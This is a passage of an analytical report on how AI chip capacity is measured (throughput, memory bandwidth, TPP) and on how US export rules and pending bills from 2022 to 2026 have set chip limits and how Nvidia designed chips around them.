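Throughput is also a reasonable guide to how fast a group of chips can train a model, since well-tuned training runs use similar shares of their chips' peak. Unlike benchmark results, throughput figures exist for nearly every chip, and an analyst using them doesn't need to know whether a company bought H100s or H200s.

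### Training and inference

Chips spend much of their time on work other than traditional training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. Writing the attempts is decode, so even developing a model can depend heavily on memory. Deployment adds more decode, and much of it now serves AI agents. Quilici and colleagues report that OpenAI's enterprise spending on agents overtook ChatGPT spending in April 2026.

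AI developers seldom say how they divide their chips among these uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the compute that five of the largest developers use for research, training and inference. Token counts allow a rough check for the world as a whole. *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates how fast the 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s could serve Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, by adjusting a formula like the step-time formula to fit 111 benchmark runs. The chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000.

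The same article cites an estimate that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens per second, including prompts. If each request produced 1,000 tokens of output, that traffic would occupy about 3% of these chips with 8,000-token prompts and 8% with 128,000-token prompts. Since the chips provide about 40% of the world's throughput, inference would need only 1 to 3% of the total.

The real share is probably much higher, because closed models may be larger than Kimi K2.6 and providers need spare chips for busy hours. But the figure suggests that serving language models used well under half of the world's AI compute at the time. The rest went to research, training and other kinds of AI, or sat idle. Inference's share is probably rising, because token traffic has been growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to serve it has been growing about 3.4-fold a year.

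China's total in H100 equivalents depends on the division between training and inference. Applying the formula that adds up the time of each phase to every chip in the table gives about 1.4 million H100s if an H100 would spend half its time on decode, and about 1.8 million at 80%. The total reaches 2.9 million only if the chips do nothing but memory-bound decode. In the large DeepSeek-R1 deployments described earlier, an H20 produced only about 40% as many tokens as an H800. At that rate, 1.5 million H20s would equal about 600,000 H100s in decode, still almost three times their H100 equivalent by throughput.

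Epoch AI now has a separate measure for inference that includes memory and communication between chips, introduced by Li (2026) in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that on this index a GB300 has roughly 25 times the H100's capacity for agentic work, but 2.5 times its 8-bit throughput. Fast links between chips account for part of the difference. A GB300 in a rack of 72 scores about 1.9 times as high as a B300 in a server of eight.

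Counted this way, the world's inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its throughput grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). The index would probably also erase most of China's gain from counting by bandwidth. A GB300 has 17 times an H20's throughput but only twice its bandwidth. If an H20 is worth 1.2 H100s in agentic work, in line with its memory, a GB300 is worth about 21 H20s. The US lead would then be at least as large as it is in H100-equivalents, though the 25-fold figure depends on the models and speeds that Epoch AI chose.

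### Capacity and operations performed

A total in H100-equivalents describes what chips could do in a second, not what they have done. It counts chips when the maker delivers them, which can be months before they run, and it doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. The operations performed also depend on how long the chips run and how much of their peak they use:

operations performed = number of chips × peak throughput × utilization × time

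According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, 100,000 H100s would take almost five months to complete a run of that size, and all 18 million H100-equivalents together would take about 19 hours. No developer controls close to that many chips, so a national or world total is a poor guide to the largest model anyone can train.

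Legal thresholds for training are based on the number of operations performed. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s reach that number in about 29 days and 10,000 H20s in about 195, but the model crosses the threshold either way. More memory bandwidth can shorten a run that includes a lot of decode, but it doesn't change the number of operations.

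Two projects can therefore fall on different sides of such a threshold even if they use the same chips for the same time. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s for 50 days. If they spend all 50 days on ordinary training at 40% utilization, they perform 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the EU threshold. If they instead spend half the time generating text for reinforcement learning, at the 4% utilization LMSYS measured for decode without expert parallelism, the total is 0.94 × 10²⁵. That is just below the threshold, even though the second model could be more capable.

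## How US export rules have measured chips

The EU threshold applies to a training run, while US export rules apply mostly to the chips used for training. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules and has to decide in advance which chips need a licence. It has changed its measure several times since 2022, mostly after Nvidia released a chip just under the previous limit.

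### Older limits on computers

Until 2006, the US controlled computer exports by "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of operations per second. The measure adjusted for the length of the numbers, so a 32-bit operation counted as two thirds of a 64-bit one. Ordinary computers kept exceeding the limits. In 1999, Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a supercomputer by the US government's definition.

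The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only floating-point operations on numbers at least 64 bits long. It multiplies the rate of these operations by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explains that this measure adds up the performance of many chips in a computer, while the newer AI controls assess each chip separately.

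A 64-bit measure suits weather models and weapons simulations but not AI, which uses much shorter numbers. Nvidia's B300 does about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second, compared with 67 trillion for the H100, so the older measure would rank the B300 far below the H100, an earlier Nvidia AI chip.

### October 2022: throughput and links

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced controls on AI chips. A chip needed a licence for export to China if its throughput multiplied by bit length was at least 4,800 and its interconnect bandwidth was at least 600 GB/s. The first measure was the forerunner of total processing performance (TPP). The second counted both directions but excluded bandwidth to the chip's own memory. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 on the first measure and exactly 600 GB/s on the second.

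A chip needed a licence only if it reached both the arithmetic limit and the link-speed limit. This combination picks out chips suited to large training clusters, which need both arithmetic and fast links, but it also meant Nvidia could avoid the requirement by lowering just one figure. Nvidia cut the link speed of the A100 and H100 to 400 GB/s and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

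Slower links between chips turned out to hinder training only slightly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software that ran much of the communication between chips at the same time as the arithmetic. Within a year of setting its limits, BIS concluded that some chips below them offered nearly the same capability for training AI models.

The 2022 rule also restricted supplying parts for Chinese supercomputers. It defined a supercomputer as any system with at least 100 PFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 PFLOP/s in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high. About 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit threshold.

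### October 2023: performance density

A year later, BIS replaced the two-part test with limits on TPP and on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor dies in square millimetres. Only dies made with advanced, non-planar transistors count toward the area. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and a die of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 19.4.

| Category | TPP | Performance density | Exports to China |
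|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any | licence, normally refused |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence, normally refused |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | advance notice, which BIS can reject |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | advance notice, which BIS can reject |

The density test was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a maker divided an H100 into four chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the main limit of 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the die area, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would need a licence. Chips with a TPP below 1,600 are free of these controls at any density, so ten chips with a TPP of 1,583 each could match an H100's peak without being covered.

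The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave no reason for dropping the interconnect test in the passage of the rule that sets out the new limits. In reply to a comment elsewhere in the document, it wrote that it "retains" the test, although neither of the new categories uses it. BIS probably dropped the test because the A800 and H800 had shown that a maker could slow a chip's links without making it much worse at training.

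The same passage justifies the limits by the need to control chips useful for training advanced AI, and it doesn't mention memory. Throughput is a sensible measure for training, but the new limits left memory bandwidth unrestricted. Nvidia made use of this within weeks by preparing three data-centre chips for China, each just under a different limit.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Limit it stays under |
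|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

The H20's die is as large as the H100's but has 15% of the throughput. The unused area helps the H20 stay under the limit on performance density, because the formula divides performance by the area of the whole die, including circuits that don't work. A maker willing to waste silicon can therefore lower a chip's density at will and still attach the fastest memory available.

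Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, has a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

BIS also extended the licence requirement to several dozen countries outside China, because Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It would generally approve applications from buyers without a Chinese parent company in those countries.

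### December 2024: memory sold separately

The first limit on memory applied to HBM stacks rather than to AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* introduced a control on HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" (a stack's bandwidth divided by its area) above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. A typical stack of HBM3, the type in the H100, delivers 819 GB/s from about 110 square millimetres, or more than 7 GB/s per square millimetre. In practice, the limit covered all HBM then in production.

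If the rule limited bandwidth per stack, a memory maker could stay under the limit by selling smaller stacks, and the customer could use more of them. Dividing bandwidth by area prevents this, as performance density does for processors.

The HBM control targeted Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which depended on foreign memory. It did not cover HBM already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling Chinese customers H20s with 96 GB of HBM each, even though Chinese chipmakers could not buy the same memory for their own processors.

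### January 2025: national quotas

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have divided countries into three groups and used TPP to set national quotas for one of them. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 18 allies and partners could receive advanced chips under a general exception. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, remained barred from receiving them. Each remaining country had a quota, normally 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

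Several smaller limits also used TPP. A buyer could receive chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without these chips counting against its country's quota. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, shipments under this exception required advance notice if they reached 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. Large cloud companies could get approval to build data centres around the world if they kept at least 75% of their total TPP in the US and allied countries.

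TPP is simple to add up, which helps explain its appeal for quotas. Under the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile, the exporter calculates each chip's TPP and sums the results. But a fixed quota allows fewer chips as they get faster. The 790 million TPP quota would have covered about 14,600 B300s. Their combined 8-bit throughput is only two thirds that of 50,000 H100s, because the B300's TPP is based on its faster 4-bit arithmetic. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, BIS declined to set quotas for later years, citing changes in security needs, world politics and the AI industry.

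The quotas also did not cover the H20. The limit on cloud companies, for example, counted only chips in category 3A090.a, so a company could have installed any number of H20s abroad without using up its allowance.

In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It left most of the text in place for another year and a half. The copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile still contained the limits for cloud companies in August 2026, and BIS formally removed the quotas in November 2026.

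### April 2025: a letter about the H20

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This was the first US restriction on AI processors to depend on memory bandwidth. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20s it could no longer sell. AMD faced a similar requirement for its MI308.

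The new test closed the gap that the H20 had used, but the government set it in letters to individual companies rather than in a public rule, so other chipmakers had no official figure to design for. Press reports put the limit on memory bandwidth at 1.4 TB/s. Nvidia's next card for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, used cheaper GDDR7 memory that ran at 1.398 TB/s, about a third of the H20's bandwidth. The memory limit therefore shaped Nvidia's design as earlier limits had, but the new card was much slower than the H20 at decode.

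The government soon reversed its policy on the H20, although the measure had not changed and the chip still needed a licence. In July, Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licences. The first ones arrived in August, under an arrangement that gave the government 15% of the revenue. By then China was discouraging its companies from buying the chip, and sales there hardly recovered.

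### January 2026: the 21,000 and 6,500 lines

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into the regulations on 15 January. The rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s.

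These two figures determine only how BIS reviews a licence application. An exporter needs a licence even for a chip below both, although some commentary describes such chips as free to export. BIS considers each application for these chips on its merits. If a chip reaches either figure, BIS starts from a presumption of denial.

| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | case by case |
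| AMD MI325X | 20,920 | 6,000 | case by case |
| Nvidia B30A (expected) | 27,000 | 4,000 | presumption of denial |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | presumption of denial |

The MI325X's TPP is 0.4% below the limit. The rule names it and the H200 as examples, so BIS probably chose the limits to fit chips it had already decided to consider. Nvidia's planned B30A exceeds the TPP limit only because of its 4-bit arithmetic. Based on half a B300, its 8-bit TPP would be 18,000, which is below the limit.

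The B200 is the only chip in the table that exceeds the bandwidth limit, and its TPP is too high for case-by-case review anyway. The bandwidth limit matters more for chips like the H20. Without it, a maker could pair a B200's memory with a low-TPP processor and still meet the TPP limit for case-by-case review. The policy also excludes new chips of that kind, because it covers only products already on sale in the US when the rule appeared.

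Total DRAM bandwidth is the combined rate at which a chip exchanges data with all its DRAM, whether inside its package (such as HBM) or outside it (such as GDDR). The definition excludes DRAM that the chip reaches over a link to other hardware, but only if that rate already counts towards the chip's interconnect bandwidth, so a maker cannot leave the traffic out of both figures. However, the rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth and only requires the applicant to report it.

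The definition counts only DRAM bandwidth, so it excludes the 80 TB/s at which Groq's first LPU reads its SRAM, even though that is twelve times the limit.

The applicant also has to meet conditions unrelated to the chip's speed. It must show that the sale won't delay US orders or take factory capacity from them, describe how the customer will screen its users, and name any remote users with parent companies in China or seven other places. An independent laboratory in the US must check the chip's specifications before each shipment. Case-by-case review covers only exports from the US to users in China or Macau. Exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere still face a presumption of denial.

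The rule also caps volume. Its introduction describes the cap as half the number of products shipped to US customers, but the regulation itself measures both exports and US shipments in aggregate TPP. This makes no difference for a single product, but it would matter if BIS let an exporter pool several, because an H200 uses no more of the cap than an H100 despite having 1.4 times the bandwidth.

The cap is based on all US sales since the product's launch, so an older chip that sold well can be exported in large numbers. If US customers had bought a million H200s, Nvidia could apply to send half a million to China. Those chips would add 46% to the Chinese total in the earlier table of Nvidia and Huawei chips if measured by throughput, but only 25% if measured by memory bandwidth, because the H20s already counted there make the bandwidth total much larger.

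### November 2026: renting chips abroad

All of these rules left Chinese companies free to rent chips in other countries. BIS had decided in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that freedom on 19 November. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social networks. The bureau argues that access to large amounts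 of computing power lets foreign companies train and run models with military or intelligence uses, wherever the chips are.

"Significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The count covers a single data centre or several linked ones that share work and data as a unit. A data centre that starts with non-Chinese customers also needs a licence if it later passes the limit by serving Chinese ones.

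The table shows how many chips of each type it takes to pass 12 million TPP, and what they provide together.

| Chip | Number of chips | 8-bit throughput (PFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (PB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 5,068 | 1,500 | 20.3 |
| Nvidia H100 | 758 | 1,500 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia H200 | 758 | 1,500 | 3.6 |
| Nvidia B300 | 223 | 1,004 | 1.8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 86 | 1,505 | 1.9 |

In ordinary training, 758 H100s, the most the limit allows, would need almost 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations at 40% of their 16-bit peak. They could match the training run of Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, at 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, in about four and a half months. A Chinese developer can still rent enough chips at a single site to train a substantial model, but not enough to train a leading one in a reasonable time.

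The same limit allows much more inference on H20s than on H100s. In the large DeepSeek-R1 deployments described earlier, an H20 produced about 40% as many tokens as an H800, which has the same TPP as an H100. At that rate, the 5,068 H20s would produce about 2.7 times as many tokens as the 758 H100s, although they have eight times the total memory bandwidth.

The new rule probably doesn't cover H20s. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers items in category 3A090 (except HBM sold separately) and computers and related products containing such chips. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of 2.9, just below both parts of 3A090.b. The letter of April 2025 restricted sales of the H20 to China but didn't change the chip's category. A foreign data centre could therefore probably rent any number of H20s to Chinese companies without needing a licence under the new rule.

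That gap may be small in practice, because Nvidia designed the H20 for China and sold most of them there. But in mid-2025, it sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, which would be roughly 57,000 chips at the price Epoch AI uses. By memory bandwidth, those equal about 68,000 H100s, or 90 times the number that would pass the limit.

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with a US parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on chip shipments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's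 term for AI.

As of early December 2026, the rule is in force, but BIS can still change it. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, and Morrison Foerster advises them to consider challenging the 12 million limit and the way the rule adds up linked sites. Data centres already above the limit when the rule appeared need a licence by 17 February to keep serving their Chinese customers.

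## Choosing a threshold that is hard to design around

Nvidia designed both the A800 and the RTX Pro 6000D to fit just under US limits, but the limit for the RTX Pro 6000D worked much better. The A800 still trained models almost as well as the A100, while the RTX Pro 6000D was much slower than the H20 at decode. A chipmaker will usually choose the cheapest redesign that meets a limit, so a limit is hard to design around when that redesign also removes the capability the regulator is worried about.

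The limit has to track that capability, which depends mostly on arithmetic for training and often on memory for decode. Exporters and customs officers have to be able to check it from a datasheet or with a short laboratory test. It should also spare harmless products, because every licence application takes up the exporter's and the government's time. These aims conflict because more limits leave less room for redesign but catch more products, and delivered throughput, the measure closest to real capability, is the hardest to check.

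### The GAIN and OVERWATCH limits

Two bills in Congress would write memory bandwidth limits into law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would make chipmakers give American buyers at least 15 days to ask for advanced chips before selling them to China or other "countries of concern". The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (S. 4456, 2026) would instead require the Commerce Department to give Congress 30 days' notice before approving a licence. Both use the same numbers to define the chips they control, which OVERWATCH calls "covered". A chip is controlled if it meets the criteria in any row of this table.

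| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| TPP | 4,800 |
| TPP with performance density | 2,400 with 1.6, or 1,600 with 3.2 |
| DRAM bandwidth | 1,400 GB/s |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1,100 GB/s |
| DRAM and interconnect bandwidth added together | 1,700 GB/s |

The first two rows largely repeat the existing rules. The DRAM limit matches the 1.4 TB/s that press reports attributed to the government's 2025 letters about the H20, and Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* describes GAIN as an attempt to deal with President Trump's decision to allow H20 sales. Both bills also cover anything "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to a chip in the existing control categories. A maker can't safely design around that wording, but nobody can tell from a datasheet whether it covers a given chip.

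OVERWATCH also has a stricter "restricted" class, for which Commerce would have to refuse every licence. This class uses only TPP and density. A chip is in it if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 21. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the much lower TPP and density limits of the covered class apply instead.

Senator Jim Banks, the bill's sponsor, presents it as writing the January 2026 rule into law (*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). But that rule also limits DRAM bandwidth to 6,500 GB/s, and the restricted class has no such limit. Suppose Nvidia launched a chip in 2027 with the H20's processor and Rubin's 22 TB/s memory. Its TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 would keep it just outside the restricted class, so Commerce could refuse to license it but wouldn't have to.

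Neither bill was law as of 5 December 2026. The Senate passed GAIN in October 2025 in a package of amendments to the annual defence bill. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) calls the package noncontroversial. Congress dropped GAIN from the final version after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Lawfare.

OVERWATCH is now close to passing by the same route. The version prepared for the Senate's defence bill in July cut the ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months, according to a news report reposted by Banks's office (*Tech*, 2026). The House passed its defence bill that month by 216 votes to 212 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add OVERWATCH and two related bills to the final package.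 His was the last approval needed, and the text could appear within days, according to Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The limits in the final text may differ from those in S. 4456, though an amendment text from the House Rules Committee (2026) has the same three bandwidth figures.

### Five chips under each kind of limit

Under the 2022 rule, a maker could escape the controls by lowering just one of two figures. The covered class is defined by an "either–or" test, so a chip is covered if it reaches any limit, and a maker has to stay under all of them. The January 2026 rule gives a chip case-by-case review only if it is below both limits. This "both-below" test is logically also an either–or test, because a chip that fails it has reached at least one limit. The January rule lets more chips through because its limits are higher.

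The next table shows whether each kind of limit catches each of five Nvidia chips. The Groq 3 LPU keeps its data in SRAM, Rubin CPX is the prefill chip that Nvidia shelved, and the RTX 5090 is a high-end gaming card from 2025. The benchmark row assumes a limit of half an H100's decode speed on DeepSeek-R1, measured per chip in a large deployment.

| | H20 | H200 | Groq 3 LPU | Rubin CPX | RTX 5090 |
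|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 9,600 | about 60,000 | about 6,700 |
| DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,000 | 4,800 | – | about 2,000 | 1,792 |
| Throughput alone (TPP of 4,800) | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DRAM bandwidth alone (1,400) | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sum of bandwidths (1,700) | yes | yes | depends on its links | yes | yes |
| Either–or (covered class) | yes | yes | yes | yes | exempt |
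| Both-below (21,000 and 6,500) | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Restricted class | no | no | yes, as a new chip | yes | exempt |
| Weight in a TPP cap (H200 = 1) | 0.15 | 1 | 0.61 | about 3.8 | 0.42 |
| Benchmark limit | no | yes | no result | no result | no result |

A throughput (TPP) limit of 4,800 misses the H20, the best-known failure of the rules so far. That limit and the DRAM limit both catch the RTX 5090, a gaming card. The bills avoid this by exempting chips that makers neither design nor market for data centres, however fast they are, whereas the existing rules exempt such chips only up to a TPP of 4,800. A buyer could still put RTX 5090s in a server, but they lack fast links to each other, and each has only 32 GB of memory, so it would take at least 21 to hold DeepSeek-R1.

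OVERWATCH's exemption for central processors doesn't cover other data-centre products, such as network switch chips. The fastest of these carry more than 6 TB/s, several times the interconnect limit. OVERWATCH doesn't mention switches, so Commerce would have to decide whether they count as chips with "digital processing units", unless Congress added a sentence to clarify this.

The DRAM limit doesn't count the 150 TB/s at which a Groq 3 LPU reads its SRAM. The bills cover this chip only because of its TPP, which a maker could reduce. A version with a seventh of the arithmetic throughput would have a TPP of 1,371, below every throughput limit, but would still do 171 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Decode for one user needs two operations per byte, so the chip could use about 86 TB/s of its bandwidth, 18 times what an H200 has. Only the limits on links would then restrict it. They might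 be enough, because a chip with half a gigabyte of memory has to share a large model with hundreds of others.

A limit that counted SRAM bandwidth for every chip would catch many harmless products, because ordinary processors read their SRAM caches very quickly. The limit could apply only to chips with more than a certain amount of SRAM, since a B200's cache holds 126 MB and a Groq 3 LPU holds about 500 MB. Lawmakers would need to raise that amount as caches grow.

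Limiting the sum of memory and interconnect bandwidth closes a smaller loophole. With separate limits, a chip could have almost 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth and almost 1,100 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth. Under the combined limit, a card with the RTX Pro 6000D's 1,398 GB/s of memory bandwidth can have only about 300 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth. A maker also can't avoid the limit by moving DRAM to the far side of a link and counting its traffic as interconnect. The sum gives both kinds of bandwidth equal weight, though nothing suggests that they are equally useful.

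OVERWATCH also doesn't define how to measure either kind of bandwidth it limits. It takes its formulas for TPP and density from the regulations as they stood on 1 January 2026, but BIS didn't publish its definition of total DRAM bandwidth until two weeks later. A chip whose links send 600 GB/s and receive 600 GB/s is over the 1,100 GB/s limit if both directions count, and well under it if only one does.

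All these limits apply to single chips, so a buyer can get around them by buying more. Three cards with 1,398 GB/s each have slightly more total bandwidth than an H20, though slow links make it harder to use them together. A cap on the total prevents this, but enforcing it requires knowing where the chips are. The Chip Security Act, another of the bills in the defence package, would require companies to track the location or inventory of advanced chips abroad. The size of the cap matters too. Introl's *The H200 Paradox* cites think tanks' warnings that the January cap could let China's domestic AI compute grow by 250%. Starting from the 1.1 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia and Huawei chips counted earlier for China, growth of that size would take about 2.7 million H200s.

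### The dispute over controlling bandwidth

Supporters of a bandwidth limit argue that inference now drives what AI can do. Reinforcement learning and AI agents both depend on decode, and an army or a surveillance agency can use a finished model without training anything. OVERWATCH, which reflects this concern, would require Commerce to certify before approving a licence that the buyer doesn't and won't support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern.

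Their best evidence is the H20, which is worth 0.15 H100s by throughput but about 0.4 for decode in large DeepSeek-R1 deployments. The counterargument is that bandwidth is also a poor measure, because by bandwidth an H20 is worth 1.19 H100s, about three times its worth for decode with this model. That is a good reason not to use bandwidth alone to count chips or set quotas, but it matters less for a licensing threshold, which only has to identify the chips worth reviewing.

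Opponents say that wider limits would catch ordinary products. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* described the first draft of GAIN as covering all fairly sophisticated processors, even chips already two years old, and said the density limit would catch Nvidia's small L2. But in the later House text the density limits start at a TPP of 1,600, so they would miss the L2, which has 1,544. The exemptions for gaming cards and central processors answer much of this objection, though not for switches. The limits would also catch more products as chips get faster, but memory bandwidth has grown much more slowly than throughput, so a bandwidth limit should go out of date more slowly than a TPP limit.

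The cost to American companies is easier to show. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion after the government restricted the H20. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) argues that the defence bill should leave out measures that harm the AI chip industry. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter, according to Faisal. S. 4456 as introduced would put more than the H20 at risk. It would cancel existing licences for covered chips and block new ones until two weeks after Commerce sends Congress a national AI strategy.

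The loss from the bandwidth limit would probably be much smaller now than in 2025. Faisal reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling H200s there under licence. Chips that Nvidia designed to stay below 1.4 TB/s would also avoid the bill's DRAM limit, as long as they stay below the other limits.

The argument about Chinese substitutes is harder to settle. Huawei's 950DT, due at the end of 2026, has as much memory bandwidth as the H20, so a customer who can't get an H20 could buy it instead. Each new Ascend user also gives developers more reason to fix Huawei's software. But Huawei's output depends mainly on how many processor dies and memory stacks it can get, and more orders won't quickly increase that supply. Beijing also discouraged its companies from buying the H20 after Washington allowed sales again, which suggests it would promote Chinese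 chips whatever the US did.

OVERWATCH leaves open whether China would stop or reduce its own chip efforts if its companies could buy American chips. The national strategy would have to answer that question and estimate what China could do with domestic chips alone. The ban on restricted chips would apply regardless of the answer.

### Benchmarks as legal limits

A benchmark would avoid many of these problems in principle. A limit on tokens per second would reflect memory, links and SRAM without a separate limit for each, and a chipmaker could get under it only by making the chip worse at the job.

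But the result would depend on the job. The H20 falls below the benchmark limit in large DeepSeek-R1 deployments, but in a single-chip test with Llama 2 13B it was 1.1 times as fast as the H100. A single LPU can't run DeepSeek-R1, so the regulator would also have to decide how many chips to test together and how to divide the result among them.

Software would cause more trouble because updates can change a chip's measured speed. New software made AMD's MI355X more than 100 times as fast on one model within a month, so a chip could test below the threshold one month and above it the next, after thousands had shipped. Chipmakers normally tune their software to score as high as possible, but an exporter hoping to avoid a licence would want a low score and could release the faster software after the sale.

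Simpler tests would be easier to enforce. Under the January rule, an independent American laboratory already has to check a chip's specifications before each shipment. It could also time a small program that repeatedly reads the same 400 MB of data. The data would fit in a Groq 3 LPU's SRAM but not in an H200's cache, so the test would measure SRAM speed on the LPU and DRAM speed on the H200, and the rule wouldn't have to define either type of memory. The laboratory would have to check that firmware wasn't slowing the chip during the test.

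BIS could also keep benchmarks out of the law and use them to decide when to change the datasheet limits. OVERWATCH would make such changes slow. Commerce couldn't add or modify a limit until two years after sending Congress the strategy, and would then need a majority vote of an interagency committee. By comparison, Nvidia had three new chips ready for China within weeks of the October 2023 rule.
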